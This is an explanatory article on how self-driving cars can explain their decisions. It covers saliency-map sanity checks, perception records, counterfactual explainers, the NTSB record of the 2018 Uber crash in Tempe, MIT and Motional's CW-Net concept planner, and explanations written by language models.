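Their method averages the activity at each location in each of PilotNet's layers of image filters. It then enlarges the averages from the top layer to the size of the layer below, multiplies the two, and repeats this down to the image, so a spot stays bright only if every layer was active there. The maps highlighted lane markings and the lower parts of cars. On a road without markings, they highlighted the parked cars along the side, and elsewhere the grass at the edge of the road. They also highlighted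 a partly hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, as far as the researchers knew, had never appeared in the training images.

Bojarski and colleagues then tested whether the highlighted areas controlled the steering. They shifted only those areas sideways in 200 images, and the steering typically changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. This is better evidence than a convincing picture, although a typical result over 200 images does not guarantee that any single map is right. The researchers had also widened the highlighted areas by 30 pixels on every side, an amount they chose by trial.

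PilotNet outputs only a steering command, and the researchers supplied the word "bush" for what lay under the bright pixels. The experiment therefore does not fully support their conclusion that PilotNet had learned to "recognize" features such as the bushes that line a road.

Kim and Canny tested whether the areas highlighted in attention maps affected the network's steering predictions. Their software grouped the bright areas into blobs, blanked out each blob in the image, and measured whether the steering prediction got worse. If it did not, the software removed the blob from the map. It removed 62% of the blobs on one set of driving videos and 58% on another, so most of the highlighted areas in the raw maps had no significant effect on the steering. For instance, the network gave weight to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand.

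Gradient maps reached this field later. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) found no notable use of them in networks that drive directly from images. *TuringPAI* (2026), which covers driving models small enough to run on a vehicle's own computer, applies integrated gradients to the path the model plans from seven camera views. During a left turn in daylight, the maps highlighted the car directly ahead, a cyclist on the right and a pedestrian near the crossing. The paper presents the maps as a visual comparison of two versions of the model, which is a fair use of them.

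Developers can also score a map by whether it highlights the right object. *Beyond the Beep* (2026) does this for a collision-warning system that makes heat maps from attention weights. It compares the maps with a danger region marked in each video, and chance would score 11.5%. A good score shows that the map agrees with human judgement about the danger. It is weaker evidence about what triggered the warning, because a map can highlight the pedestrian when the network was responding to something else.

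### Maps that survived the loss of the network's training

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that stays the same cannot be showing it. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

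Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random.

The plus and minus signs in the integrated gradients maps became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird in the photograph stayed visible for much longer. Anyone judging by eye could have mistaken the randomized network's map for a real explanation.

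Adebayo and colleagues found that the failing maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training. In the street scene, a crisp outline of the pedestrian might therefore mean only that her coat is darker than the van.

The tests also have weaknesses. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images and the task. When the researchers built pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the correct answer, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. The outcome also depends on the measure of similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tests maps on medical images, one map seemed almost unchanged after the researchers had randomised the network, scoring 0.963 for similarity, where 1 means a perfect match. But the most important tenth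 of the image overlapped with the original by only 0.109, about what chance would give.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to networks that find and label objects, a task closer to what a car's perception system does. Much of the early evidence came from convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Many newer networks are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate every patch to the others.

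Nishankar and colleagues ran their 13 methods on eight networks and found that a method's ranking on convolutional networks did not reliably predict its ranking on transformers. Grad-CAM and its relatives scored best at locating objects on most of the networks, but a stricter pixel-by-pixel check showed that much of this lead came from a lenient scoring rule. The methods scored almost the same on a common measure of faithfulness. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that explanations from bigger networks are not consistently better at locating objects.

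Attention maps are no more reliable. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) advises readers to treat them as qualitative pictures rather than faithful measures of importance, partly because a few odd patches dominate the maps of several modern transformers.

Some maps pass a basic test of whether they reflect what a network has learned. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM maps of a network for reading hand signs became nearly uniform when the researchers randomised its last stages, as they should. A related method produced tidier maps that fitted closely around the fingers, but the researchers judged Grad-CAM's broad blobs more faithful to the network, because it gathers evidence from the whole hand.

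It is therefore unsafe to trust or dismiss heat maps as a group. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), the stability of an explanation depends on the combination of model and method. A developer has to test the particular method on the particular network in the car. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that anyone who publishes such maps also report a randomisation test and a measure of faithfulness.

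### What engineers get out of them

An engineer can use an imperfect map because she can test what it suggests. Suppose a car keeps braking on an empty road, and the maps for most of those events highlight shadows. She can edit the shadows out of the recorded images and run the network again. If the braking score stays high, she has lost only a few hours. If it falls, she has found a wrong cue, like the snow behind the wolves in Zerilli's example, and she can add more shadowed roads to the training data.

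*Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) uses the maps in a similar way. It adapts a steering network from American roads to Australian ones, where traffic keeps left, and compares the network's maps to check whether it has come to rely on the right road features. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) examines features inside a driving network. In one of its examples, the most active features differed considerably from those that most affected the planned path, so an engineer who looked only at the most active ones would have misread the decision. This approach is close to concept-based explanation, which uses ideas such as "pedestrian" instead of pixels.

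Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, found a use that doesn't require anyone to look at the map. They worked with three networks that plan a car's path from six camera views. To find the image regions that mattered, they scored each set of regions, R, in two ways:

sufficiency(R) = −‖path from R alone − original path‖

necessity(R) = ‖path without R − original path‖

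A set of regions scores well if the network plans nearly the same path when it receives only those regions, and a very different path when they are missing. Using both scores guards against choosing regions that duplicate information elsewhere in the image, and against mistaking a disruption that hiding any region would cause for evidence that these regions matter.

Yang and colleagues then measured how concentrated each map was, on the theory that a planner relying on one small part of the view is fragile. Given one scene where the planned path hit something and one where it did not, their measures identified the collision about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the number and layout of the objects in the scene instead gave only 55% to 64%. The result held for scenes the researchers had set aside. But the scenes were recorded and no car drove the planned paths, so it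 isn't clear how well the warning would work on the road.

*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) notes that a heat map may not satisfy even the developer of a steering system, who needs to know why a region mattered to fix anything. One answer is to measure the influence of objects instead of pixels. The model in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) estimates how much each detected object matters to the car's driving, and can handle about 1,100 objects a second on one ordinary processor. Because the model works with objects the car has already detected, an engineer can look up how the car classified each one.

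### Pictures that do show a judgement

Semantic segmentation also produces a coloured overlay on the camera image, and people easily confuse it with a heat map. *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2025), from the German Aerospace Center, even calls it "saliency mapping". Unlike a heat map, this overlay shows what the system took something to be. A segmentation network assigns every pixel to a class, such as "pedestrian", "vehicle" or "road", and the display gives each class its own colour. A cardboard figure would get a different colour from a pedestrian if the network had a class for it and recognised it.

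Passengers can read it too. *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021) reports two online studies. In the first, 32 people watched five videos of a simulated ride through a busy city. One video had no display. The others coloured either just the road users or the traffic signs as well, on a tablet in the car or directly over the objects as if on the windscreen.

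The windscreen version with signs did best. Average trust was 5.17, against 4.29 without a display, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People also rated their awareness of the situation significantly higher, at 19.56 against 16.25. The tablet versions took more mental effort than the windscreen versions, probably because people had to match the small picture to the street.

In the simulation, the colouring was perfect. For the second study, Colley and colleagues filmed a real drive through the German city of Ulm and used one of the best segmentation networks of the time to colour the footage. The 41 new participants again felt more aware of the situation with the colours (21.02, against 16.61 without) and thought the car was better at recognising things. But average trust was nearly the same, at 3.32 with the colours and 3.31 without.

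An unchanged average may hide both increases and decreases in trust. One participant wrote that the display "made me realize, how bad the recognition still works" and said they had trusted the car too much without it. The colours flickered where the network kept changing its classification. Some participants found this annoying, but the researchers had deliberately kept the flicker to show uncertainty. A manufacturer that smoothed the display would please those passengers but hide the network's uncertainty from everyone in the car.

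These studies measured how aware people felt, but did not require them to notice or react to a hazard. The segmentation network was not driving the car in Ulm, so its colours could not explain that car's decisions.

It is also unclear how much the benefit depends on segmentation in particular. *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?* (Colley, Krauß and colleagues, 2021) compared four displays in virtual reality with 20 people. All four raised trust and the feeling of safety compared with no display, with little difference between them. *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) found that people gave lower ratings to displays predicting what other road users would do than to displays of what the car had detected or planned. When people disliked a display, they also thought less of the car's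 abilities, so a poor display can lead people to underrate the car.

The 16 people tested in *I Drive — You Trust* (Wiegand, Schmidmaier and colleagues, 2019), however, found the detected objects and their predicted movement the most useful elements for understanding a situation. A good display may also need to colour only a few kinds of object. In *How different levels of semantic segmentation affect human perception of driving scenes*, scenes coloured this way usually served people as well as a realistic view, and sometimes better.

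After a sudden stop, a segmentation display still doesn't show who or what made the car brake, which a heat map is meant to show. If a pedestrian steps out while three other people are standing on the pavement, the display gives all four the same colour. If the main system missed her and the backup brake stopped the car, the display might give her the colour of the van behind her.

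## How can a car report what it took the object to be?

In cars that keep perception and planning separate, the perception system passes the planner a list of its judgements. This list contains information that heat maps and coloured displays leave out. An explainer, the program that composes the answer for the passenger, can read the list directly.

### What the entry contains

When the planner orders the stop in the scene with the van, the entry for the pedestrian might look like this (apart from the distance, the numbers are invented):

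| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Kind, with confidence | Pedestrian 0.86, unknown object 0.10, cyclist 0.04 |
| Position | 18 m ahead, just inside the car's lane |
| Speed and direction | 1.5 m/s, across the lane |
| Predicted path | In the car's lane for the next 2 seconds |
| Time tracked | 0.2 seconds |

The confidence values are scores the network gives to each kind of object. Unless the developers have checked these scores against recorded drives, a score of 0.86 can't be taken to mean that the label is right 86% of the time.

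The predicted path is usually the least reliable part. The software estimates speed and direction from several sightings of the same object. It has very few sightings of a pedestrian who has just emerged from behind a van, so the predicted path depends heavily on the developers' assumptions about how pedestrians behave.

In Omeiza's proposed design, the explainer receives data from the perception system, the planner and the vehicle controls. The perception data includes the uncertainty in detecting and tracking each object. The explainer can answer a passenger's questions one at a time, or give an accident investigator a log covering a chosen period.

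### Why the car could not brake gently

At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres every second. The constant deceleration, a, that stops a car from speed v within distance d is:

a = v² / 2d = 13.9² / (2 × 18) ≈ 5.4 m/s²

Suppose the developers count anything up to 3 m/s² as gentle, which is firmer than the 2 m/s² in the earlier example. The distance the car needs is then:

d = v² / 2a = 13.9² / (2 × 3) ≈ 32 m

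That is 14 metres more than it has.

To find out which facts belong in the explanation, the explainer can change the entry, run the planner again and see whether the decision changes. The results might be:

| Change to the entry | What the planner does | Words this supports |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the pedestrian | Drives on | "A pedestrian..." |
| Leave her standing on the pavement | Drives on | "...stepped out..." |
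| Put her 35 m ahead | Brakes at 2.8 m/s² | "...too close for gentle braking" |
| Call her an unknown object | Still brakes at 5.4 m/s² | "Something" would do as well as "a pedestrian" |

The first three rows give the sentence "A pedestrian stepped out too close for gentle braking." The last row shows that "pedestrian" can accurately report the car's judgement of the object even if that label did not affect the stop.

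The third row also gives a contrast for a passenger who asks for more detail: "If she had been 35 metres away, the car would have slowed gently." This is true only if the brakes take hold within about 0.2 seconds. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car would need to brake at 3.1 m/s² from 35 metres, just over the gentle limit, and at 7.0 m/s² from 18 metres. The explainer should therefore use the car's real delay.

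The car should probably save the 35-metre contrast for answering a follow-up question, because people in the study by Gyevnar and colleagues rated explanations that imagine a different scene slightly lower than others. "Too close for gentle braking" also conveys the purpose of the braking, because it implies that the car would have hit her if it had braked more gently.

### Turning the record into a sentence

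The simplest explainer fills in a template. Omeiza describes each observation by the object's kind, action and position, then combines it with the car's action and any relevant road rule. In the street scene, this could give "The car stopped because a pedestrian was crossing in its lane." A template can't mention an object that isn't in the record, but the explainer still needs a way to choose which objects to mention, because the street may also contain a cyclist, a traffic light and three people on the pavement.

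Omeiza uses decision trees to make that choice. A decision tree predicts an action from the answers to a series of questions about the record, such as whether the traffic light is red or what is in the car's lane. He trained a random forest, a large set of trees whose predictions are combined by vote, on about 9.5 hours of annotated video recorded in London while a driving instructor drove and commented aloud.

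To answer "why?", the software picks a representative tree from those that voted for the action and follows that tree's questions down to the prediction. It merges overlapping conditions, so "closer than 50 metres" and "closer than 10 metres" become "closer than 10 metres". It then drops the conditions that contributed much less than the strongest one and puts the rest into words. To answer "what if?", it goes back up the tree to the nearest question where a different answer would have led to a different action.

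The forest predicted the correct action in 75% of test cases. Twenty drivers judged explanations for 12 short clips. On average, 14 of them rated the "why" explanations for stops fully correct, but only two or three did so for moves into the right lane. In one clip, the forest misclassified a lane change as driving straight on, so the explanation was for something the car had not done.

Omeiza also reported the forest's uncertainty about each prediction, hoping to help listeners judge how far to trust the explanation. Uncertainty was a poor guide, because when the forest was more certain, explanations for stops and moves to the right matched the human-written ones better, but explanations for driving on and moving left matched them worse.

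This explainer would have trouble with the van scene because it has only four actions (stopping, moving on and changing lane to either side), so it cannot explain why a stop was hard rather than gentle. The forest is also a stand-in trained to imitate the driving, so Omeiza calls its explanations approximate and says he cannot guarantee that they are faithful.

### Simulating what would have happened otherwise

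An explainer can avoid the stand-in by using the car's own planner. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this called CEMA. The planner must be able to simulate how traffic might develop, with some randomness in what other road users do.

CEMA rewinds the recorded scene to a moment before the action being explained. It then simulates many versions of what could have happened next (100 in the tests) and records whether the car takes the same action in each. Finally, it fits a simple statistical model to find which behaviour by other road users best predicts the action.

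One second before the stop, the car in the street scene was 32 metres from the point where the pedestrian emerged. In some simulated versions, she steps out at once and the car brakes gently. In others, she waits a second and the car brakes hard. In still others, she stays behind the van and the car drives on. Hard braking therefore correlates with her stepping out late, so CEMA reports that as the cause.

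To find the purpose of the braking, CEMA rewinds only to just before it, when the pedestrian is already in the lane. It then compares average results, including collisions and travel time, between versions of the scene where the car brakes hard and versions where it does not. Here the largest difference would probably be in collisions, so the answer would be "to avoid a collision".

Running many simulated versions also helps when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the decision. In one of Omeiza's clips, the car stopped behind a stationary vehicle at a red light, and his explainer named only the light. The car would probably still have stopped if either the light or the vehicle had been removed, so changing one thing at a time could suggest that neither mattered. Varying both across the simulations can reveal each as a cause.

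In four simulated traffic scenes, CEMA found causes that agreed with explanations from the planner's designers. It still found the main causes when the researchers increased the traffic in one scene to 20 vehicles, most of them irrelevant. When asked why the car would change lanes, its explanation was that this would shorten the trip. The explanation after a second "why?" was that the vehicle ahead would be slower, and after a third, that this vehicle was about to slow down and turn right.

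The researchers also asked 200 people to rate CEMA's explanations alongside the best human-written ones from an earlier survey. When participants weren't told which explanations came from CEMA, they rated the human ones 0.22 points lower on a five-point scale.

None of the four scenes was an emergency stop, and the car could always observe the position and speed of every vehicle. In the van example, the pedestrian is hidden and isn't in the car's record one second before the stop, so the simulations would include her only if someone added her with hindsight. If the van stayed parked in every simulation, CEMA would also never name it as a cause, although a passenger might want to know that it was hiding her.

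Howard and Kunze (2023) applied counterfactual simulation to 3,396 scenes of recorded traffic to work out which drivers had influenced which others (*Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour*). CEMA words its answers with a fixed grammar program, partly because neural text generators can make things up. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025), however, combines counterfactual simulations with a language model.

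### Checking whether the judgement is reasonable

All these explainers accept the record without checking it. If perception has listed a shadow as a pedestrian, they will produce a fluent sentence about a pedestrian. In *Self-Explanation and Self-Driving*, a talk she gave as an MIT doctoral student, Leilani Gilpin proposed putting a monitor around perception to check whether its output is reasonable given the state of the rest of the car.

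The monitor was part of a larger system for explaining a car's behaviour from its internal logs. The system detects moments when something changed, such as the brakes coming on, and checks them against rules about what should happen together. For example, a driver probably shouldn't be accelerating in a sharp turn. It records which signals each conclusion depends on, and this chain of dependencies becomes the explanation. Gilpin also wanted the parts of a car to explain themselves to one another, so that engineers could correct or disable a part whose explanation was inadequate.

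For the street scene, a monitor might have rules that pedestrians do not move at 15 m/s and that parked vans do not slide sideways. If the perception system reported a pedestrian at that speed, the explainer could output "The car classified an object as a pedestrian, but the speed it measured was too high for one." This is more useful than stating confidently that there was a pedestrian, particularly after false braking.

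Later projects use such rules to correct perception. *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2025) compares a traffic light's label with the behaviour of nearby vehicles, since vehicles facing a red light should be stopped. In a driving simulator, the improvement depended strongly on how many images the rules applied to. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) argues for hand-written rules to cover situations that are rare in a network's training data. A car that corrects its labels should log both the original and the corrected label, because the planner may have braked in response to the corrected one.

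A judgement's plausibility does not prove it right or wrong. For example, the sensible-sounding rule that people cross at crosswalks would count against a correct detection of someone crossing elsewhere.

### What the software recorded in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a modified Volvo SUV that was driving itself at about 70 km/h with a safety operator behind the wheel. Gilpin, speaking soon afterwards, complained that outsiders had only a video and no data from inside the car. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) later supplied the record:

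| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the left lane and not moving |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
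| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the SUV's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough. But each time her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It then predicted her path based on the new label. It generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along it, and that unknown objects would stay where they were.

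The developers had not designed the software to consider that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her path from her measured speed if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. A monitor could have flagged the repeated changes in classification, because an object cannot change from a vehicle into a bicycle.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer round the object. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. The speeds in NTSB's timeline put the SUV about 22 metres from the point of impact at that moment, so by the formula used for the street scene, it had to brake at about 8.4 m/s² to stop in time. Police tests found that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which in theory is just enough if the brakes act instantly.

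However, Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². If avoiding a crash required harder braking, or braking that built up faster than a set limit, the software held off braking for one second. During that time, it could recheck the hazard and the operator could take over, but it did not alert her that the delay had started. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. In the scene with the van, the car would travel 14 of the 18 metres during a one-second delay.

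When the delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, braking within the limit could not prevent the crash. The design did not allow the software to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the pedestrian at about 63 km/h.

The record covers only the software's part in the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor management of safety risks among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of the crash.

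### What a heat map would have missed

The pedestrian becomes visible in the SUV's forward-camera video only about two seconds before impact. Radar had detected her 3.6 seconds before that, so for most of the time between detection and impact, a heat map over the camera image would have had no visible pedestrian to highlight. Once she was visible, the map might well have shown a red patch on her in every frame. An investigator could have learned from it that she influenced the network, but not that the software had labelled her a bicycle, discarded her track or delayed the brakes.

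The SUV's speed could also have misled the investigator. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the SUV was already slowing slightly for a right turn at the next intersection, according to a plan the software had made two seconds earlier. Together with a red patch on the pedestrian, the slowing would look like a reaction to her.

Uber's engineers could also see from the record what to repair. They changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes and to consider that pedestrians may cross away from crosswalks. They also removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard to make a crash less severe. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the crash data through a later version of the software and reported that it would have recognised a pedestrian at about 88 metres and begun braking more than four seconds before the time of impact. This was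 Uber's own simulation. The later version also included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much each repair contributed.

### When the record is wrong or incomplete

At 2.5 seconds before impact, the message "The car has detected a bicycle travelling along the next lane" would have accurately reported the software's output, but it would have been false because the pedestrian was walking across the road. An explanation built from the record repeats any mistake in it, and a passenger who didn't see the street has no way to notice the mistake.

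A single label also hides how close the scores were. An explainer that gives only the top-scoring label will report "pedestrian" whether the scores are 0.86 for a pedestrian and 0.10 for an unknown object, or 0.48 and 0.46. If two scores are close, it could use a word that covers both, such as "someone" for a pedestrian or a cyclist, and "something" when the object may not be a person at all. It should also check how long the label has lasted. In Tempe, the label kept changing, which a high score at any one moment would not have shown.

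The record also may not show why the software chose a label. The NTSB's timeline lists when "vehicle" became "bicycle", but not what in the lidar data caused the change. Omeiza acknowledges that his method has the same gap, because it leaves out the logic inside perception, which accident investigators would need. A heat map for the "bicycle" score might help an engineer look for the cause, provided it passes the tests for such maps.

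An end-to-end network may keep no record of what it took the object to be. If a language model generates the explanation "a pedestrian stepped out", that sentence alone is not evidence that the network took the object to be a pedestrian.

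## How can we tell whether the stated reason is the real one?

"A pedestrian stepped out" is a plausible explanation for almost any hard stop on a street lined with parked vans. It is faithful only if the car braked because of a pedestrian, or because its software wrongly detected one. A passenger can tell whether a reason is plausible by hearing it, but finding out whether it is faithful requires experiments on the software.

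The basic experiment is to change the stated cause, keep everything else the same, and see whether the decision changes. In the street scene, an engineer could erase the pedestrian from the recorded camera images, fill the gap with empty road and run the software again. If the software generates a written reason on each run, there are four possible results:

| | The car still brakes | The car drives on |
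|---|---|---|
| The new reason still mentions her | Neither the braking nor the reason seems to depend on her | The braking depended on her, but the reason did not |
| The new reason leaves her out | The reason depended on her, but the braking may not have | Both depended on her, as they should |

The car may still brake after the engineer erases the pedestrian from the scene, even if it had responded to her, because a second hazard, such as a cyclist just beyond her, may be enough to stop it. The edit can also distort the result if it leaves her shadow on the road. As a control, the engineer can erase something irrelevant, such as a litter bin on the pavement, and check that the braking stays the same.

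An engineer can also make the change inside the software or in the written reason itself. Each change tests a different link between the stated reason and the braking.

### A planner that has to use named concepts

The most direct way to make an explanation faithful is to build it into the decision. Researchers at MIT and Motional, a robotaxi developer, did this with the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net). They first described it in a 2024 preprint by Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and published it in *Nature* on 2 September 2026.

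Motional's experimental planner gives a score to each path the car might take. In the original design, the score comes from a long list of numbers that mean nothing to a person. CW-Net adds a concept classifier just before the final scoring stage. This is a network trained to estimate how far a named description, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", applies. In simplified notation, the calculation for each candidate path p is:

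z(p) = E(scene, p)

c(p) = G(z(p))

s(p) = F(c(p))

E is the part of the original network that turns the scene into unnamed numbers, z. G, the concept classifier, turns those numbers into one value between 0 and 1 for each concept. F, the final stage, computes the score, s, and the car takes the path with the best score. The original planner computed the score directly from z. In CW-Net, F receives only the concept values, so anything that affects the score must pass through them.

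Suppose the planner in the street scene had just two concepts and the final stage computed s = −5 × (close to pedestrian) − 1 × (moving slowly). With invented values, the scores would be:

| Candidate path | Close to pedestrian | Moving slowly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.9 | 0.1 | −4.6 |
| Brake hard | 0.2 | 0.9 | −1.9 |

Braking has the higher score, so the planner brakes. An engineer can now run the basic test without editing any images. If she sets "close to pedestrian" to 0 for both paths, driving on scores −0.1 and braking scores −0.9, so the planner drives on. This shows that the planner braked because of the pedestrian concept.

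The researchers trained the classifier on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each with several labelled concepts, according to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. They also designed CW-Net to imitate the original planner's decisions, so that adding the concepts would not make the car drive worse. Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer and one of the paper's senior authors, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that driving performance differed by less than 1% in comparisons with leading planning algorithms. Centrum.cz's *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu* notes that several authors have ties to Motional and that a patent application covers the technology, both of which the paper declares.

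### Three stops on a private track

The researchers installed CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi and drove it on a private track with a safety driver, who could see the concept values as the car moved. In three situations the car stopped for reasons that were hard to guess from the driver's seat.

In one case, the car kept stopping near a passenger pick-up zone, beside some parked cars. The display showed a raised value for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car relative to the parked cars, the value fell and the car drove on. This does not fully confirm the explanation, because moving the car also changed its view of everything else. In the preprint, this case used a variant of CW-Net that runs in parallel with the planner and does not control the car. The display could therefore have shown "close to another vehicle" while the planner was responding to something else, so the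 evidence for this explanation has to come from what happened when the driver moved the car.

In another situation, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The researchers removed the cone, and the car stopped again in the same place. CW-Net had shown a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no stopped vehicle. Tomov describes the planner as "hallucinating" one because of its training data.

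Removing the cone applied the basic test on a real road. It showed that the car would stop without the cone, but not that the imaginary vehicle was the cause. To test that, an engineer would hold "approaching stopped vehicle" near zero and check whether the planner then kept driving. If it did, "the planner reacted as if a vehicle had stopped ahead" would be a faithful explanation, even though "a vehicle had stopped ahead" would be false. The faithful explanation would have helped the driver far more than a confident statement about a vehicle nobody could see.

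In the last case, the car consistently stopped for a cyclist, and the driver reasonably assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the value for the cyclist concept stayed low. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* explains that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the researchers had not set up the experimental planner to receive information about cyclists. The planner chose a path that would have caused a collision, and the car stopped only because the backup braking system overrode it.

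The driver became more careful around the cyclist before anyone knew the full cause, which is a good result for a warning display. But the low value alone could not identify the fault, because it could have meant that the planner was ignoring the cyclist or that the classifier was poor at recognising cyclists. Centrum.cz reports that the bicycle concept was one of the weaker ones. The researchers needed a follow-up analysis to establish that the backup had done the braking.

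Published summaries of this case differ. MIT AeroAstro's article attributes the problem to a model that "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist", while Tomov and The Rundown report that the car did detect the cyclist. An engineer who relied on the MIT article might start by repairing the perception system, even though it was working.

### What "causally faithful" covers

Motional and MIT both call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful. The claim has a sound basis, because the final scoring stage in the main version of CW-Net depends only on the concept values. However, the claim is narrower than a driver might think.

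A concept value can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose "close to pedestrian" usually comes out at 0.90 on dry roads and 0.94 on wet ones, because the difference helped the final stage imitate the original planner. The car would then brake earlier in the rain, but the display would give the same reason both times. Researchers call this concept leakage. Training encourages it because the original planner could use everything in z, while CW-Net has to reproduce the same decisions from the named concepts alone. So the tiny loss of driving performance may mean that the concepts cover what matters for driving, or that their values are carrying extra information.

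An engineer could check by rounding every concept value to 0 or 1 before the final stage. If the car then drove much worse, the final stage had been relying on information in the fractions that the concept names do not describe.

The classifier's accuracy is another reason to check whether the stated reasons are the real ones. The preprint reports a recall of 77%, the share of real occurrences of its concepts that the classifier finds, and a precision of 23%, the share of its positive reports that are correct. At those rates, if a concept applied 100 times, the classifier would report it correctly 77 times and falsely about 258 times. Low precision is common for rare events, and the figures vary by concept. But if a planner drives almost as well as before using concepts that are so often mislabelled, it may well be relying on something other than what the labels describe.

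CW-Net explains the planner's choice of path. In Motional's cyclist test, the car braked because a separate system overruled the planner, and no concept triggered that intervention. This contradicts Tomov's claim that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it and the car can identify which one. Explaining the whole car's behavior also requires a record of which component ordered the braking, and the display should probably show that first.

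### What people learned from the concepts

For the preprint, Kenny and colleagues tested CW-Net's explanations online with 120 people. Participants agreed much less with the safety driver's mistaken belief about the car when they had the explanations, with an average agreement of 3.37, compared with 5.46 without them.

But in a fourth case, which the researchers left out of their main results, the explanation was wrong and still swayed participants. The same kind of display can apparently either correct a mistaken belief or create one, so a change in belief cannot show that an explanation is faithful.

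The Rundown describes two online studies in the *Nature* version. One involved nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts. The other analysed data from 99 people and compared the concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering. The researchers reported that explanations helped people predict the car's behaviour, including during surprising events in the larger study. The larger study used recordings of a person driving the car on public roads, so the concepts on the screen did not control the driving that participants saw.

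The comparison with speed and steering is fair because a driver can already get those from the dashboard and the wheel. It is unknown whether the extra understanding prevents crashes. The researchers call CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner. They add that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, which a supervising driver may not have just after a hard stop.

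### Reasons written by a language model

CW-Net can only use concepts that somebody has named in advance. A language model can produce ordinary sentences about a loose dog, a burst water main or anything else, but it is hard to show that those sentences describe what made the car brake.

In the loosest arrangement, the language model runs alongside the driving system as a separate component. *What's Happening* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes one such interpreter, built with GPT-4 in a driving simulator. The driving system sends it information about the surroundings and the car's speed, braking and changes of direction. The interpreter stays silent in normal driving, announces the manoeuvre when the car turns, and adds a reason in an emergency, such as "Pedestrian ahead, stop and wait."

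Luo and colleagues judged their system by passengers' trust, which rose by more than 8% on average across ordinary driving, poor visibility and emergency braking. This doesn't test whether the explanations were faithful, because a false reason might have raised trust just as much. GPT-4 played no part in the driving, so its reasons could be no more accurate than the information it received.

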